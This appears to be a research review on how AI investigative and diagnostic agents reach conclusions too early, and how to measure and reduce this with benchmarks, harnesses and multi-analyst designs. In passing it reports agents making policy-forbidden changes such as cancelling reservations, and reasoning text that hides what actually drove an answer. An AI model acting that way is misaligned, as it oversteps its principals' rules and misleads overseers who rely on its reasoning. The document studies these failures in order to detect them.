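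Receiving instructions in pieces lowered the models' scores by about 0.19 on average. To estimate how much the models' own earlier replies contributed to this loss, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering roughly a seventh of the loss.

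This average is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the change fixed 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. It helped with calls to software tools and hurt with programming, where a model's earlier work is often worth keeping. In a smaller sample, filler text of the original length worked equally well, so the improvement wasn't due to a shorter conversation.

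Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the harm, because they chose conversations with bad results and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by luck on a second attempt. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

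Seeing its own earlier decisions to wait can also keep a model from answering. In MedEVM, a model that has waited for 20 turns sees all 20 of those decisions. When Feng and colleagues showed DeepSeek V4 Flash only its last two decisions, the share of cases it never answered fell from 39.5% to 1%. Its accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points, so it had withheld few correct answers. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same change cut unanswered cases from 56% to 36%. Changing the response format and the way the software processed its replies then raised its accuracy from 46.5% to 75%, so much of its apparent reluctance to answer came from the test's set-up.

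The evidence therefore suggests that models do tend to continue as they began, though the effect is uneven. An agent that has already written down a diagnosis could stick to it for this reason. MedEVM doesn't test this, because a model's first answer ends the case.

### Following someone else's lead

Sometimes the early hypothesis comes from the user. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models, which varied in their reasoning settings, on 61 difficult published cases. Each version diagnosed every case first without a clinician's notes and then with them. In one condition, the notes left out the right diagnosis and proposed next steps that a doctor pursuing a wrong diagnosis might take.

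The misleading notes made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis in their lists. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped almost none. Good notes helped all 21 versions, by 20.4 points on average, although some of that gain probably came from copying, since the notes contained the answer.

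For an investigative agent, the effect on next steps may matter more, because those steps determine what evidence it sees. GPT-4o made far more of the clinician's harmful suggestions after reading the misleading notes than it did without them, an increase of 34 percentage points. Suggestions from others can lead to premature closure if the agent runs only the checks that someone who believed the wrong explanation would choose, as Meyer's students did after hearing the family doctor's diagnosis. They can't explain the early answers in MedEVM, where nobody gave the models an opinion.

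More reasoning reduced the harm in some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent benefit. Reasoning made the Qwen models worse in MedEVM, but the task there was different. Lopez and colleagues gave the models the whole case at the start, so extra reasoning could help them check the clinician's view against the evidence. In MedEVM, a model that reasoned after the first few findings had very little evidence to check, and the right decision was to wait for more.

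## How can premature closure be measured in an agent?

The most direct method is to establish in advance when the evidence becomes sufficient and then count how often the agent concludes before that point. This takes a lot of preparation, so researchers often use easier measures, but these can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent concludes too early.

### Ten runs of the checkout case

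Suppose testers replay the checkout failure to an agent ten times, revealing one piece of evidence per turn in a fixed order. The database query that exposes the lock arrives at turn 12, so that turn is the sufficiency boundary. After each turn, the agent either names a cause or waits.

| What the agent did | Runs | Named the right cause |
|---|---|---|
| Concluded before turn 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Concluded at turn 12 | 3 | 3 |
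| Never concluded | 1 | 0 |

The agent's accuracy is 50%, and its rate of premature closure is 60%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because two runs were both premature and correct. In those runs the agent guessed the lock before anything had ruled out the leak, and an accuracy score counts these lucky guesses as fully correct.

An agent that always waited until turn 12 but misread the query result half the time would also score 50%, with no premature closure. An agent that named the lock at turn 12 in five runs and never concluded in the other five would get the same score. A developer can't tell from accuracy alone which of these problems to fix.

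Accuracy also depends on whether testers count the run that never concluded. Leaving it out raises accuracy only from 50% to 56%, but the same choice can have a much larger effect. In the later tests by Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 34% of all cases but in about 85% of the cases it answered. Reporting only the higher figure would hide the fact that the model usually failed to answer.

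Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. With six premature conclusions out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. More runs would narrow that range, but only for this one failure. To learn about the agent in general, testers need many different cases.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What testers observe | What they need to know | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
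| Stopping time against the boundary | When the agent concludes | When the evidence becomes sufficient | A sensible early stop counts as an error |
| False action | Whether the agent answers when no answer is valid | That no valid answer exists | An agent that never answers gets a perfect score |
| Share of available evidence requested | How much the agent looks at | Everything it could have looked at | Trivial items count as much as decisive ones |
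| Recovery from early errors | Whether the agent corrects a wrong first hypothesis | The right answer at each stage | An agent that keeps changing its mind can score well |
| Labels on traces | What the agent wrote and did | A clear definition of each error | Labellers may be influenced by the outcome, or by fluent writing |

The five people who checked the MedEVM boundaries disagreed slightly about where each boundary lies. Their answers for the same case had an average standard deviation of 0.84 turns. This disagreement matters most for agents that stop close to the boundary. When Feng and colleagues applied a two-turn tolerance, the rate of premature answers from Qwen3.8 27B fell from 36.6% to 21.0%.

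A turn number can mark the boundary only if the evidence arrives in a fixed order. If the checkout agent chooses its own checks, it might query the database at turn 2 and immediately have sufficient evidence, or pull memory graphs for 40 turns and never have it. Testers should then define the boundary by the evidence the agent has found. They can list the findings that would rule out every other hypothesis and check whether the agent had them when it concluded.

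False action is much easier to test, because nobody has to decide when the evidence becomes sufficient. The exam questions that Handler and colleagues left intact are essential to the test, because without them an agent that always abstained would look ideal. To test an investigative agent, testers could block access to the database so that no available evidence could distinguish the leak from the lock, making "undetermined" the right conclusion. But an agent that passes this test may still stop too soon when the database is available.

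Braitsch and colleagues calculated the share of evidence requested by dividing the number of items a model requested by the number available in that round. Suppose the checkout system offers 20 checks, 19 graphs and the database query. An agent that pulls every graph but never queries the database scores 95%, while one that runs only the database query scores 5%, even though it finds the cause. It would be more useful to record whether the agent requested the items that could distinguish between its leading hypotheses.

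To measure recovery, testers need an early hypothesis to compare with the final one. OncoRounds got one by making models commit to a diagnosis in every round, but writing down a diagnosis may encourage anchoring. Testers can avoid this by copying the conversation, asking the model for its best guess in the copy, and then discarding the copy. Feng and colleagues used this method to measure the models' beliefs without disturbing the runs.

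Recovery rates are also hard to compare between models because a strong model makes few early mistakes, probably on the hardest cases. It would be fairer to give every model the same wrong hypothesis at the start, as Meyer's team did with medical students. Testers should also count how often a model abandons a correct hypothesis, since a model that switched at random would recover from many of its mistakes. In OncoRounds, GPT-5.2 Reasoning lost full marks on two of the 11 diagnoses it had initially got right, and Qwen3 Next 80B lost them on five of six, although some of these losses occurred because the standard for a correct answer rose.

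Labelling traces doesn't require an answer key, so companies can use it on agents already in use. But a labeller can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had AI models judge 2,160 runs of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The main judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs.

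Human annotators confirmed that in 11 of the runs the agent made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The main judge passed at least ten of these runs, and a judge based on a stronger model passed six. When the stronger judge also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct runs. A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one.

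Im calls these errors "premature commitments", but they are forbidden actions rather than early diagnoses. The rule also had an unfair advantage because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was expected. Still, the result is a good reason to check specific events in a trace wherever possible. A short program can check whether the agent queried the database before it blamed a memory leak, regardless of how polite or well written the report is.

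### When repeated runs agree

Without an answer key, agreement between several runs of an agent can be mistaken for a sign that it has investigated properly. Mehta and Datta looked for signs of agreement inside the model before the runs had finished. They ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 encyclopedia questions. At each step, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model is processing.

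They then compared the hidden states from different runs of the same question using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂, it is

cos(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (*h*₁ · *h*₂) / (|*h*₁| × |*h*₂|).

Ten runs make 45 pairs. Mehta and Datta average over all the pairs and call the resulting measure "representational commitment". A high value at step 4 means the runs have reached similar internal states by then.

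Questions with more similar hidden states at step 4 had runs that varied less in length (correlation −0.35). The researchers found this correlation by searching 55 combinations of step and layer (a stage of processing inside the model), but it remained statistically significant after they corrected for that search. They also found negative correlations in two other models, and a stronger one (−0.83) when Llama answered a different set of questions.

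Overlap in the retrieved text explains much of this, because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar material to process and similar next steps. This overlap predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added almost no predictive power. The correlation also came entirely from the easy questions, and on the hard ones it was −0.02.

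Similarity also did not show whether the agent had settled on a right answer or a wrong one. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly, and 0.932 on the 21 where it was usually wrong but tended to give the same answer. The two groups overlapped, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The measure might still help testers decide where to spend more effort. From the first four steps of three runs, a monitor could predict which questions would produce variable behaviour with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all ten runs, the score was 0.97. However, the 0.97 comes from an easier version of the task that leaves out the middle 60% of questions, and the 0.81 appears to as well. The monitor also predicts whether runs will vary in length, not whether they will stop too soon.

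Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle by telling it, after step 3, to commit to a strategy and not change it. For comparison, some runs received a neutral message of the same length, and others received no message.

| | No message | Neutral message | Told to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
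| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

Telling the agent to commit reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral message. The 15% reduction compared with no message was not statistically significant after correction, and accuracy didn't improve. All four questions that the agent had consistently got wrong without a message stayed consistently wrong. The neutral message made the hidden states more similar, even though the runs became, if anything, more variable, so giving every run the same text can raise the similarity score.

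Agreement between runs is poor evidence that a conclusion is correct. If all ten runs of the checkout agent begin with the same memory graph, all ten may conclude that a leak is the cause, and their agreement shows only that the graph leads the agent to that conclusion. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least some of the runs are wrong, and the engineer can look for a check that would settle the matter. Mehta and Datta do not claim to have measured premature closure itself. To do that, they would have to show that an agent settled on a conclusion before it had gathered or used evidence that would have changed the course of its investigation.

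### Does the written reasoning show what the model is weighing?

The text of a trace only partly shows which hypotheses the model is considering, although people who label traces usually assume otherwise. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with two other signs of what the models would answer. One was a probe, a small program trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. The other was forced answering, in which the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.

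On fairly easy questions that mostly tested recall, both methods could predict the final answer long before another AI model could tell from the text. The model had in effect already chosen, but it kept writing as if it were still deciding. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed the answer about as early as its internal activity did, while GPT-OSS 120B's text still lagged, but by less. Nearly all remarks about backtracking or suddenly realising something appeared in responses where the probe had also detected a large shift. Such remarks are therefore some evidence of real reconsideration, although they didn't reliably coincide with the moment of the shift.

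In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in nine open models. The text and the internal signs of commitment agreed at only 61.9% of steps on whether the model had reached the answer. Most mismatches came after the answer had apparently settled. But the researchers tracked only the correct answer, so a model that had internally settled on a wrong one would count as undecided. *Drop the Act* (2026) has the same limitation, because it defines the commitment point as the earliest step at which a model would answer correctly if told to stop and answer. To study premature closure, testers need to track whichever hypothesis the agent eventually reports, as Boppana and colleagues did.

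It's also hard to tell from the text of a model's reasoning which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut off a model's reasoning after each step and had the model finish it 50 times, to see how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, this changed nothing, but the second time it found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text were far from reliable at identifying such steps.

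The same experiment gives some evidence that models don't usually commit to an answer at the start. When small Qwen models got a maths problem wrong, they had been committed to the wrong answer from the first step in only 1% to 3% of cases, or 12% in reasoning mode. This may not hold for an agent that receives evidence gradually, because a maths problem provides all its information at once.

Sometimes an agent's written reasoning omits the cause of an error. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a misleading hint changes a model's answer while its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. A labeller could not detect the hint's influence by reading the trace, but testers could by running the case with and without the hint and comparing the answers, as Lopez's team did with the clinicians' notes.

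An agent's actions are another source of evidence about its beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models choose which experiments to run next, and estimated each model's beliefs both from a judge model's reading of its reasoning and from the experiments it proposed. It found no sign that the models clung to their initial beliefs, most of which seemed to disappear at the first update. Prior information had helped the models little, and performance scores alone wouldn't have shown whether they were clinging to it or ignoring it.

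Testers could also ask the agent to keep a registry like the one described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), which lists each hypothesis, how strongly the agent believes it, and the evidence behind every change in that belief. An agent that only planned its work never wrote down a belief and updated it. A registry makes the agent's stated reasoning much easier to check, but the agent assigns the numbers itself. If it records a 40% chance of a database lock and then never checks the database, the engineer should give more weight to the missing check than to the recorded probability.

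### A test that combines the measures

A good test would use many cases whose causes are known, including some from which testers have removed the decisive evidence. Before any agent runs, experts would list the findings that settle each case. Testers would then present the evidence to each agent in a fixed order to measure when it stops, and also let it investigate the cases freely to see whether it looks for the right evidence.

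The testers would also plant evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs and reports that in 68 of them (72%), something in the trace contradicted the agent's mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. They never mentioned it in 41 and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and correct themselves. Planting evidence in a representative set of runs would show this.

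In the checkout case, testers could plant a log showing that memory use had been flat for weeks and then began to climb on every server in the same minute. A slow leak probably wouldn't cause that, but the log doesn't reveal the lock. They could insert the log at turn 4, 8 or 11 in different runs. If the agent takes it seriously at turn 4 but dismisses it at turn 11, after seven more turns of blaming a leak, that would suggest anchoring.

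Each of these runs needs a control because almost any added text can change what a model does. Feng and colleagues made two versions of the same case, adding a repeated finding to one and an irrelevant remark, such as a comment about the weather, to the other. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Testers should therefore copy the conversation just before the insertion, add the contrary log to one copy and a neutral log of similar length to the other, and repeat this often enough to distinguish the contrary log's effect from chance.

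They should then record whether the agent mentions the log, whether its next check could test another hypothesis, and whether its conclusion changes. The next check is probably the most informative, because an agent can mention contrary evidence without taking it seriously, and it can be right to keep its conclusion if a further check supports it. Some agents don't even mention what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted complete solutions to programming tasks where agents would find them. When a judge model classified runs on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, it labeled over 96% of them as runs where the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution it had seen.

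Testers can also copy the conversation at several points in each run and force the copy to answer. Unlike a probe, this works on models whose internal activity is inaccessible. The answers show roughly when the agent starts to favour a hypothesis and whether later evidence can still lead it to a different one. Favouring a hypothesis at turn 3 isn't necessarily premature closure, since the agent may still be testing it. Labelling the traces can then help explain what went wrong, provided the labellers don't know which runs succeeded.

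Finally, the score should include the cost of waiting, or the safest strategy will be to wait for everything. With a cost *c* per turn, a cost *L* for a wrong conclusion and a cost *D* for leaving a solvable case open, the loss from a run is

loss = *c* × turns used + *L* (if wrong) + *D* (if left open).

A correct conclusion three turns after the boundary then gets a slightly larger penalty than one made on time, and never concluding gets a much larger one. In the cases without decisive evidence, *D* is zero, because the agent should leave them open.

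A tester could score the ten checkout runs by giving 1 penalty point for each turn, 100 for a wrong conclusion and 40 for leaving the case open. The six early conclusions all came at turn 5, and the run that never concluded lasted 20 turns. The two lucky guesses get 5 points each, the four wrong conclusions 105 each, the three well-timed ones 12 each, and the unfinished run 60. The average is 52.6, compared with 12 for an agent that always waits until turn 12 and is always right. Testers should still report early, on-time, late and missing conclusions separately, because different mistakes can produce the same average.

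If the penalty for a wrong conclusion is only 10, the six early runs have an average total penalty of 11.7, slightly less than the 12 for waiting for the database query. Concluding at turn 5 is still premature by the boundary, but it is no longer a bad decision. Testers should therefore run the same cases with both penalties for a wrong conclusion and state the penalty in the prompt. If the agent concludes at turn 5 both times, it isn't taking that penalty into account.

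## What makes an agent keep alternatives open?

An agent keeps alternatives open best when its design makes it look for evidence that would distinguish its leading hypothesis from the alternatives. Asking for more hypotheses, or for more votes from the same model, helps less and sometimes lowers accuracy.

### Telling the model to think more broadly

The easiest remedy to try is an instruction. The safety prompt that Handler and colleagues tested reduced false action, but much of it remained. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, compared three other instructions in simulated consultations. An AI model played a patient who had already settled on a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever supported it, although the contradicting facts stayed in the conversation. After three rounds, the model being tested chose one of four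 answers to a medical exam question.

The patient's insistence lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 to 39 percentage points. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects restored 2.5 to 5.5 points in each. The other two instructions were less reliable. A warning about the patient's bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points, and an instruction to separate objective from subjective information step by step made four of the six models less accurate, one of them by 7 points.

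The models were old (GPT-4o was the best of them), and few real patients are so stubborn. Still, adding a sentence takes almost no effort and gained about 4 points on average, so more demanding remedies should have to gain more than that.

### Giving the diagnosis to a second model

Zuo and colleagues also tested a more expensive remedy, called a dual-system framework. One model talks to the patient, then a second model reads the transcript and chooses the diagnosis. The second model is OpenAI's o1-mini, which is built for longer reasoning. The split is meant to keep a model that has been agreeable for three rounds from also making the final decision.

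This raised accuracy with the biased patient by 10 to 39 points in five of the six models, compared with letting the first model do both jobs. GPT-4o lost 1 point. But o1-mini scored 85.1% when it did both jobs, and no pairing scored above 75.5%. The pairings also gained 3 to 17 points with patients who had no favourite diagnosis, where there was no bias to resist, so much of the improvement came from using a stronger model. A test of the separation alone would have given the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that had held the conversation.

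Using a separate model for diagnosis also can't repair a bad interview. When GPT-4o interviewed the patient and o1-mini made the diagnosis, the biased patient still lowered the score by 12 points, compared with 2 when o1-mini did both. The transcript evidently passed the patient's framing, and perhaps GPT-4o's acceptance of it, on to o1-mini. The case for pairing the models is mainly practical, since a designer may want to use a fast, fluent model for the conversation and pay for slower reasoning only once.

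### Separating a diagnosis from permission to submit it

Feng and colleagues went further with EVD-Harness, software that wraps around an unmodified model and decides when its diagnosis may count. They tested it on MedEVM. After each new finding, the harness works as follows:

1. It adds the finding to a complete patient record and retrieves pages from a reference wiki. The wiki, which the researchers compiled from published case reports outside the test, describes diseases that doctors confuse and the findings that tell them apart.
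2. The model reads the record and the pages, then proposes a diagnosis or waits. It sees only its last two decisions, so a long run of waiting is less likely to perpetuate itself.
3. If the model proposes a diagnosis, the same model reviews it in a separate conversation. The review has to explain which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, say whether missing information could change the choice, and quote the patient record.
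4. An ordinary program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record. If the review accepted the diagnosis but a quotation fails, the model gets one chance to correct it.
5. The harness submits the diagnosis only if the review accepts it, finds no remaining gap and has valid quotations. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

In the case of the man with the fungus ball in his ear, if the model proposed ordinary fluid behind the eardrum at turn seven, the review would require findings that favoured fluid over fungus, and the record would not yet contain any. However, the quotation check proves only that a quoted finding exists. The review still relies on the model's own judgement that the finding supports the diagnosis.

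With the harness, accuracy rose in all five models, by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points. Early answers also became less common, falling from 50.2% of cases to 14.9% in Qwen3.8 27B. Every model left fewer cases unanswered, so the drop in early answers didn't come from models failing to answer. The harness achieved this without the answer key that forced waiting relied on. It also made the models harder to mislead. When the researchers planted strong evidence for a wrong diagnosis, the models alone submitted that diagnosis before the correcting evidence arrived in 27% to 66% of cases, compared with 6% to 16% with the harness.

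### How much of the gain comes from the wiki?

Claude Opus 4.8 made the 51-point gain, and most of it came from changes that have little to do with weighing evidence. On a sample of 200 cases, a shorter history and changes to the response format doubled its accuracy to 75.0%, and adding the wiki and the review raised it to 86.5%.

The table shows accuracy on those 200 cases with the format and history held constant, so the differences come only from the wiki and the review.

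| Model | Neither | Review only | Wiki only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.0% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 86.5% |

In every model except Opus, the wiki alone added 12 to 22 points and the review alone only 4 to 11. The wiki also did more to prevent early answers. Qwen3.8 27B answered early in 47.0% of cases with the review alone and in 19.5% with the wiki alone. Mamede and colleagues would predict this from their work with doctors.

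The wiki's effect does not come entirely from the knowledge in it, though. When Feng and colleagues kept the review but supplied three randomly chosen pages, Qwen3.8 27B's rate of early wrong answers fell from 26.0% to 12.5%, while its accuracy rose by 1 point. Three other models showed a similar pattern. Extra reading seems to slow a model down even when it is irrelevant, but slowing down by itself improved accuracy very little.

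A better comparison presented the same relevant pages either as plain disease summaries or organized by which findings each pair of candidate diagnoses shares and which distinguish them. The second format added another 4 to 6 points in every model. Since the pages were identical, the gain must come from drawing the model's attention to the comparison between diagnoses.

The review can also do harm. On a separate set of exam questions that gave all the facts at once, the wiki without the review was best for every model, and adding the review lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points. With the review, Qwen3 32B scored slightly lower than when it gave a single direct answer. The review can only pass or block a proposal, so most of the lost points were right answers that it blocked. Demanding more evidence makes sense when more is coming, but otherwise the agent needs a way to give its best answer and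 say what remains uncertain.

An agent that investigates outages would need a wiki of its own, with entries such as "a memory leak and a queue of stuck payments both increase memory use; a query for locks tells them apart". A company could compile one from past incidents, but it wouldn't cover new kinds of fault. MedEVM also gives the model ten candidate diagnoses, so the harness never has to generate the right one. And each proposed diagnosis requires at least one extra call to the model.

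### A component that attacks the leading hypothesis

In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built an agent that has to come up with its own hypotheses. It diagnoses mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults by questioning the user. Their running example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start because a capacitor, which gives the motor its starting push, has worn out.

The Diagnostic Reasoner interviews the user and forms a diagnosis. The Hypothesis Investigator first lists possible causes using only the original problem description, then goes through the user's answers and adjusts the weight of each cause. The Counterfactual Investigator names an observation that would count against the leading cause and suggests a question about it. If the leading cause is a blocked pipe, it might suggest asking whether water flows normally once the pump is running, because a lasting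 blockage would prevent that.

The Reasoner isn't given the Hypothesis Investigator's list, so the two can disagree. When they do, the agent asks a question that would distinguish between their diagnoses, such as whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. When they agree, the agent asks about a rival cause that no answer has tested yet. It stops when no such rival remains, when it has no useful question left, or after 20 questions. It doesn't use a confidence threshold to decide when to stop, which is sensible given how overconfident models can be.

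The weights change by a cautious version of Bayes' rule. If *w* is the weight of a cause and *f* measures how well the latest answer fits it, then

new *w* = (*w* × *f*) / (the sum of *w* × *f* over all causes).

The designers cap the ratio between any two values of *f* at 2. Suppose a blockage has a weight of 0.6 and the capacitor 0.2, a ratio of 3 to 1. Even an answer that almost rules out a blockage can only reduce this to 1.5 to 1, and a second such answer is needed to put the capacitor ahead. The cap protects against a single misleading answer but makes the weights respond slowly to a decisive one. This matters less because the weights don't settle the final diagnosis. The Reasoner's diagnosis stands unless a quoted observation favours the alternative and passes a separate check.

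The test used 100 solved problems from technical forums, with an AI model playing the user. To score 100, the agent had to identify both the right part and the right kind of failure. It averaged 79.2. The agent's underlying model scored 72.8 when it simply reasoned and asked its own questions, and 67.3 when it answered at once. The confidence intervals for the top two overlap, but the agent also led by 6 to 8 points when the researchers ran it on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the advantage is probably real.

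The Counterfactual Investigator's challenges and follow-up questions contributed much more to its performance than its weight updates did. Removing the challenges lowered its score by 5.2 points and removing the follow-up questions lowered it by 4.2, while removing the weight updates lowered it by only 0.7. The agent asked 5.2 questions per case, compared with 3.7 for the simpler interactive method. Ten people who tried it on their own problems preferred it overall, but rated its time efficiency 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the direct answer.

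Marozzo and Liò also ran a version of Tree of Thoughts, a method that branches into many lines of reasoning and prunes the weak ones. It considered 21 hypotheses per case, more than twice as many as their own agent, but scored 61.5, lower than answering directly. It had good candidates but chose badly among them. An ideal judge picking from its hypotheses would have scored 84.0, slightly more than one picking from the direct answer's list. Their own agent had the same problem to a lesser degree, scoring 79.2 where an ideal judge would have scored 89.2.

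A user's wrong guess still influenced the agent. When the researchers added a wrong guess to the problem description in ten cases, the average score fell from 80 to 76, and the agent adopted the guess twice. They tested only their own agent this way, so it isn't clear that the challenges made it more resistant than a simpler agent.

### Analysts who work apart

Another way to protect an agent from someone else's guess is to hide it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for driverless mining trucks at Volvo Autonomous Solutions. When a truck behaves unexpectedly, somebody files a short ticket, often with a theory about the cause. The system rewrites the ticket to keep the observations and remove the theory, then extracts a timeline of events from the truck's recording.

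Up to five AI analysts then work in separate sessions. One builds a fault tree, which traces a symptom to the combinations of conditions that could produce it. Another repeatedly looks for the cause of each effect and compares where the fault appeared with where it could have appeared but didn't. A third follows the program code, and a fourth looks for recent changes that might have introduced the fault. Only the fifth is given the reporter's theory, and it must look for evidence for and against it. Analysts must give counter-evidence for every hypothesis or state that they found none. The system then merges hypotheses that describe the same mechanism and ranks them, partly by how many analysts proposed each one.

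One incident shows the benefit of withholding the reporter's theory from some analysts. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. A single agent with the same model and tools followed this theory in all three of its hypotheses. The analyst that built the fault tree had been told about the excess speed but not the theory, and it found that the extra speed had switched off the search for dangerous terrain. In a different incident, only the analyst with access to the reporter's theory found the right cause, so withholding the theory from every analyst would have been a mistake.

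Across 12 past incidents, the system named the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, compared with 8 for the single agent, a difference that could be luck. When the researchers also counted how precisely each had located the fault, the system did better in four cases and worse in two. Its median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. The study did not compare the system with nine runs of the single agent, which would have cost about the same. Anthropic's test of pooled auditing agents also lacked an equal-cost comparison.

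In three cases the system pointed to a file or module that the engineers had fixed, but two human experts rejected all of its explanations of the failure. One expert accepted at least one explanation in nine cases, and the other did in only four. They didn't rate the single agent's explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether separate analysts explain failures better than a single agent does.

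### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

The ranking rule favors hypotheses that several analysts share. In the ramp incident, only one analyst had found the disabled terrain search, so the correct hypothesis came third. Seegers and colleagues report that eight of the nine highest-ranked hypotheses that an expert accepted came from two or more analysts. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the rule had already pushed shared hypotheses up the ranking and the experts saw only the top three.

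All the analysts ran on one model, Claude Sonnet 5. If that model tends towards a wrong explanation, adding more runs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. Suppose a case has two possible causes and the model picks the right one in 40% of runs. A majority of 11 runs is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs about 2%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the runs are statistically independent. The runs don't influence each other, but they share the model's tendency towards the wrong answer.

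A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that taking a majority vote over repeated answers lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), on average 89% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers to a hard science question matched its most common answer, but the level of agreement had a correlation of only 0.20 with whether that answer was right. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that when the majority answer from five open models was wrong, a fixed preference for particular wrong answers on each question was enough to account for almost all of the agreement.

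Using different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

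Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged how one sentence relates to another, so they were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, when independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss on a different task, with ten judges worth about 3.5, and neither new prompt styles nor different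 model families removed the shared errors.

In all of these studies, every model or run answered from the same information. Investigators can do better if they gather different evidence. If one analyst blames a database lock after reading the code and another blames it after querying the database, the engineer has two reasons to believe it, even if both analysts run on the same model. The truck analysts could make their own queries, but they all started from the same extracted timeline. The extraction step looks for anomalies, so the timeline could omit a cause that leaves none, such as a message that never arrived.

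*MedEinst* (2026) recommends a different rule for combining diagnoses, in which one finding that distinguishes two diseases can overrule the majority. In the case of the truck on the ramp, a log entry showing that the terrain search was off would have deserved more weight than any number of analysts who blamed the speed control.

### What a wider search costs

More exploration often improves accuracy only slightly. In *Graph of States* (2026), a group of agents reasoning step by step found the right diagnosis in 21% of difficult medical cases, at a cost of $0.07 per case. The broadest search raised this to 23% but cost $0.73. A method that tracked its hypotheses and directed the search towards one at a time reached 32% for $0.12.

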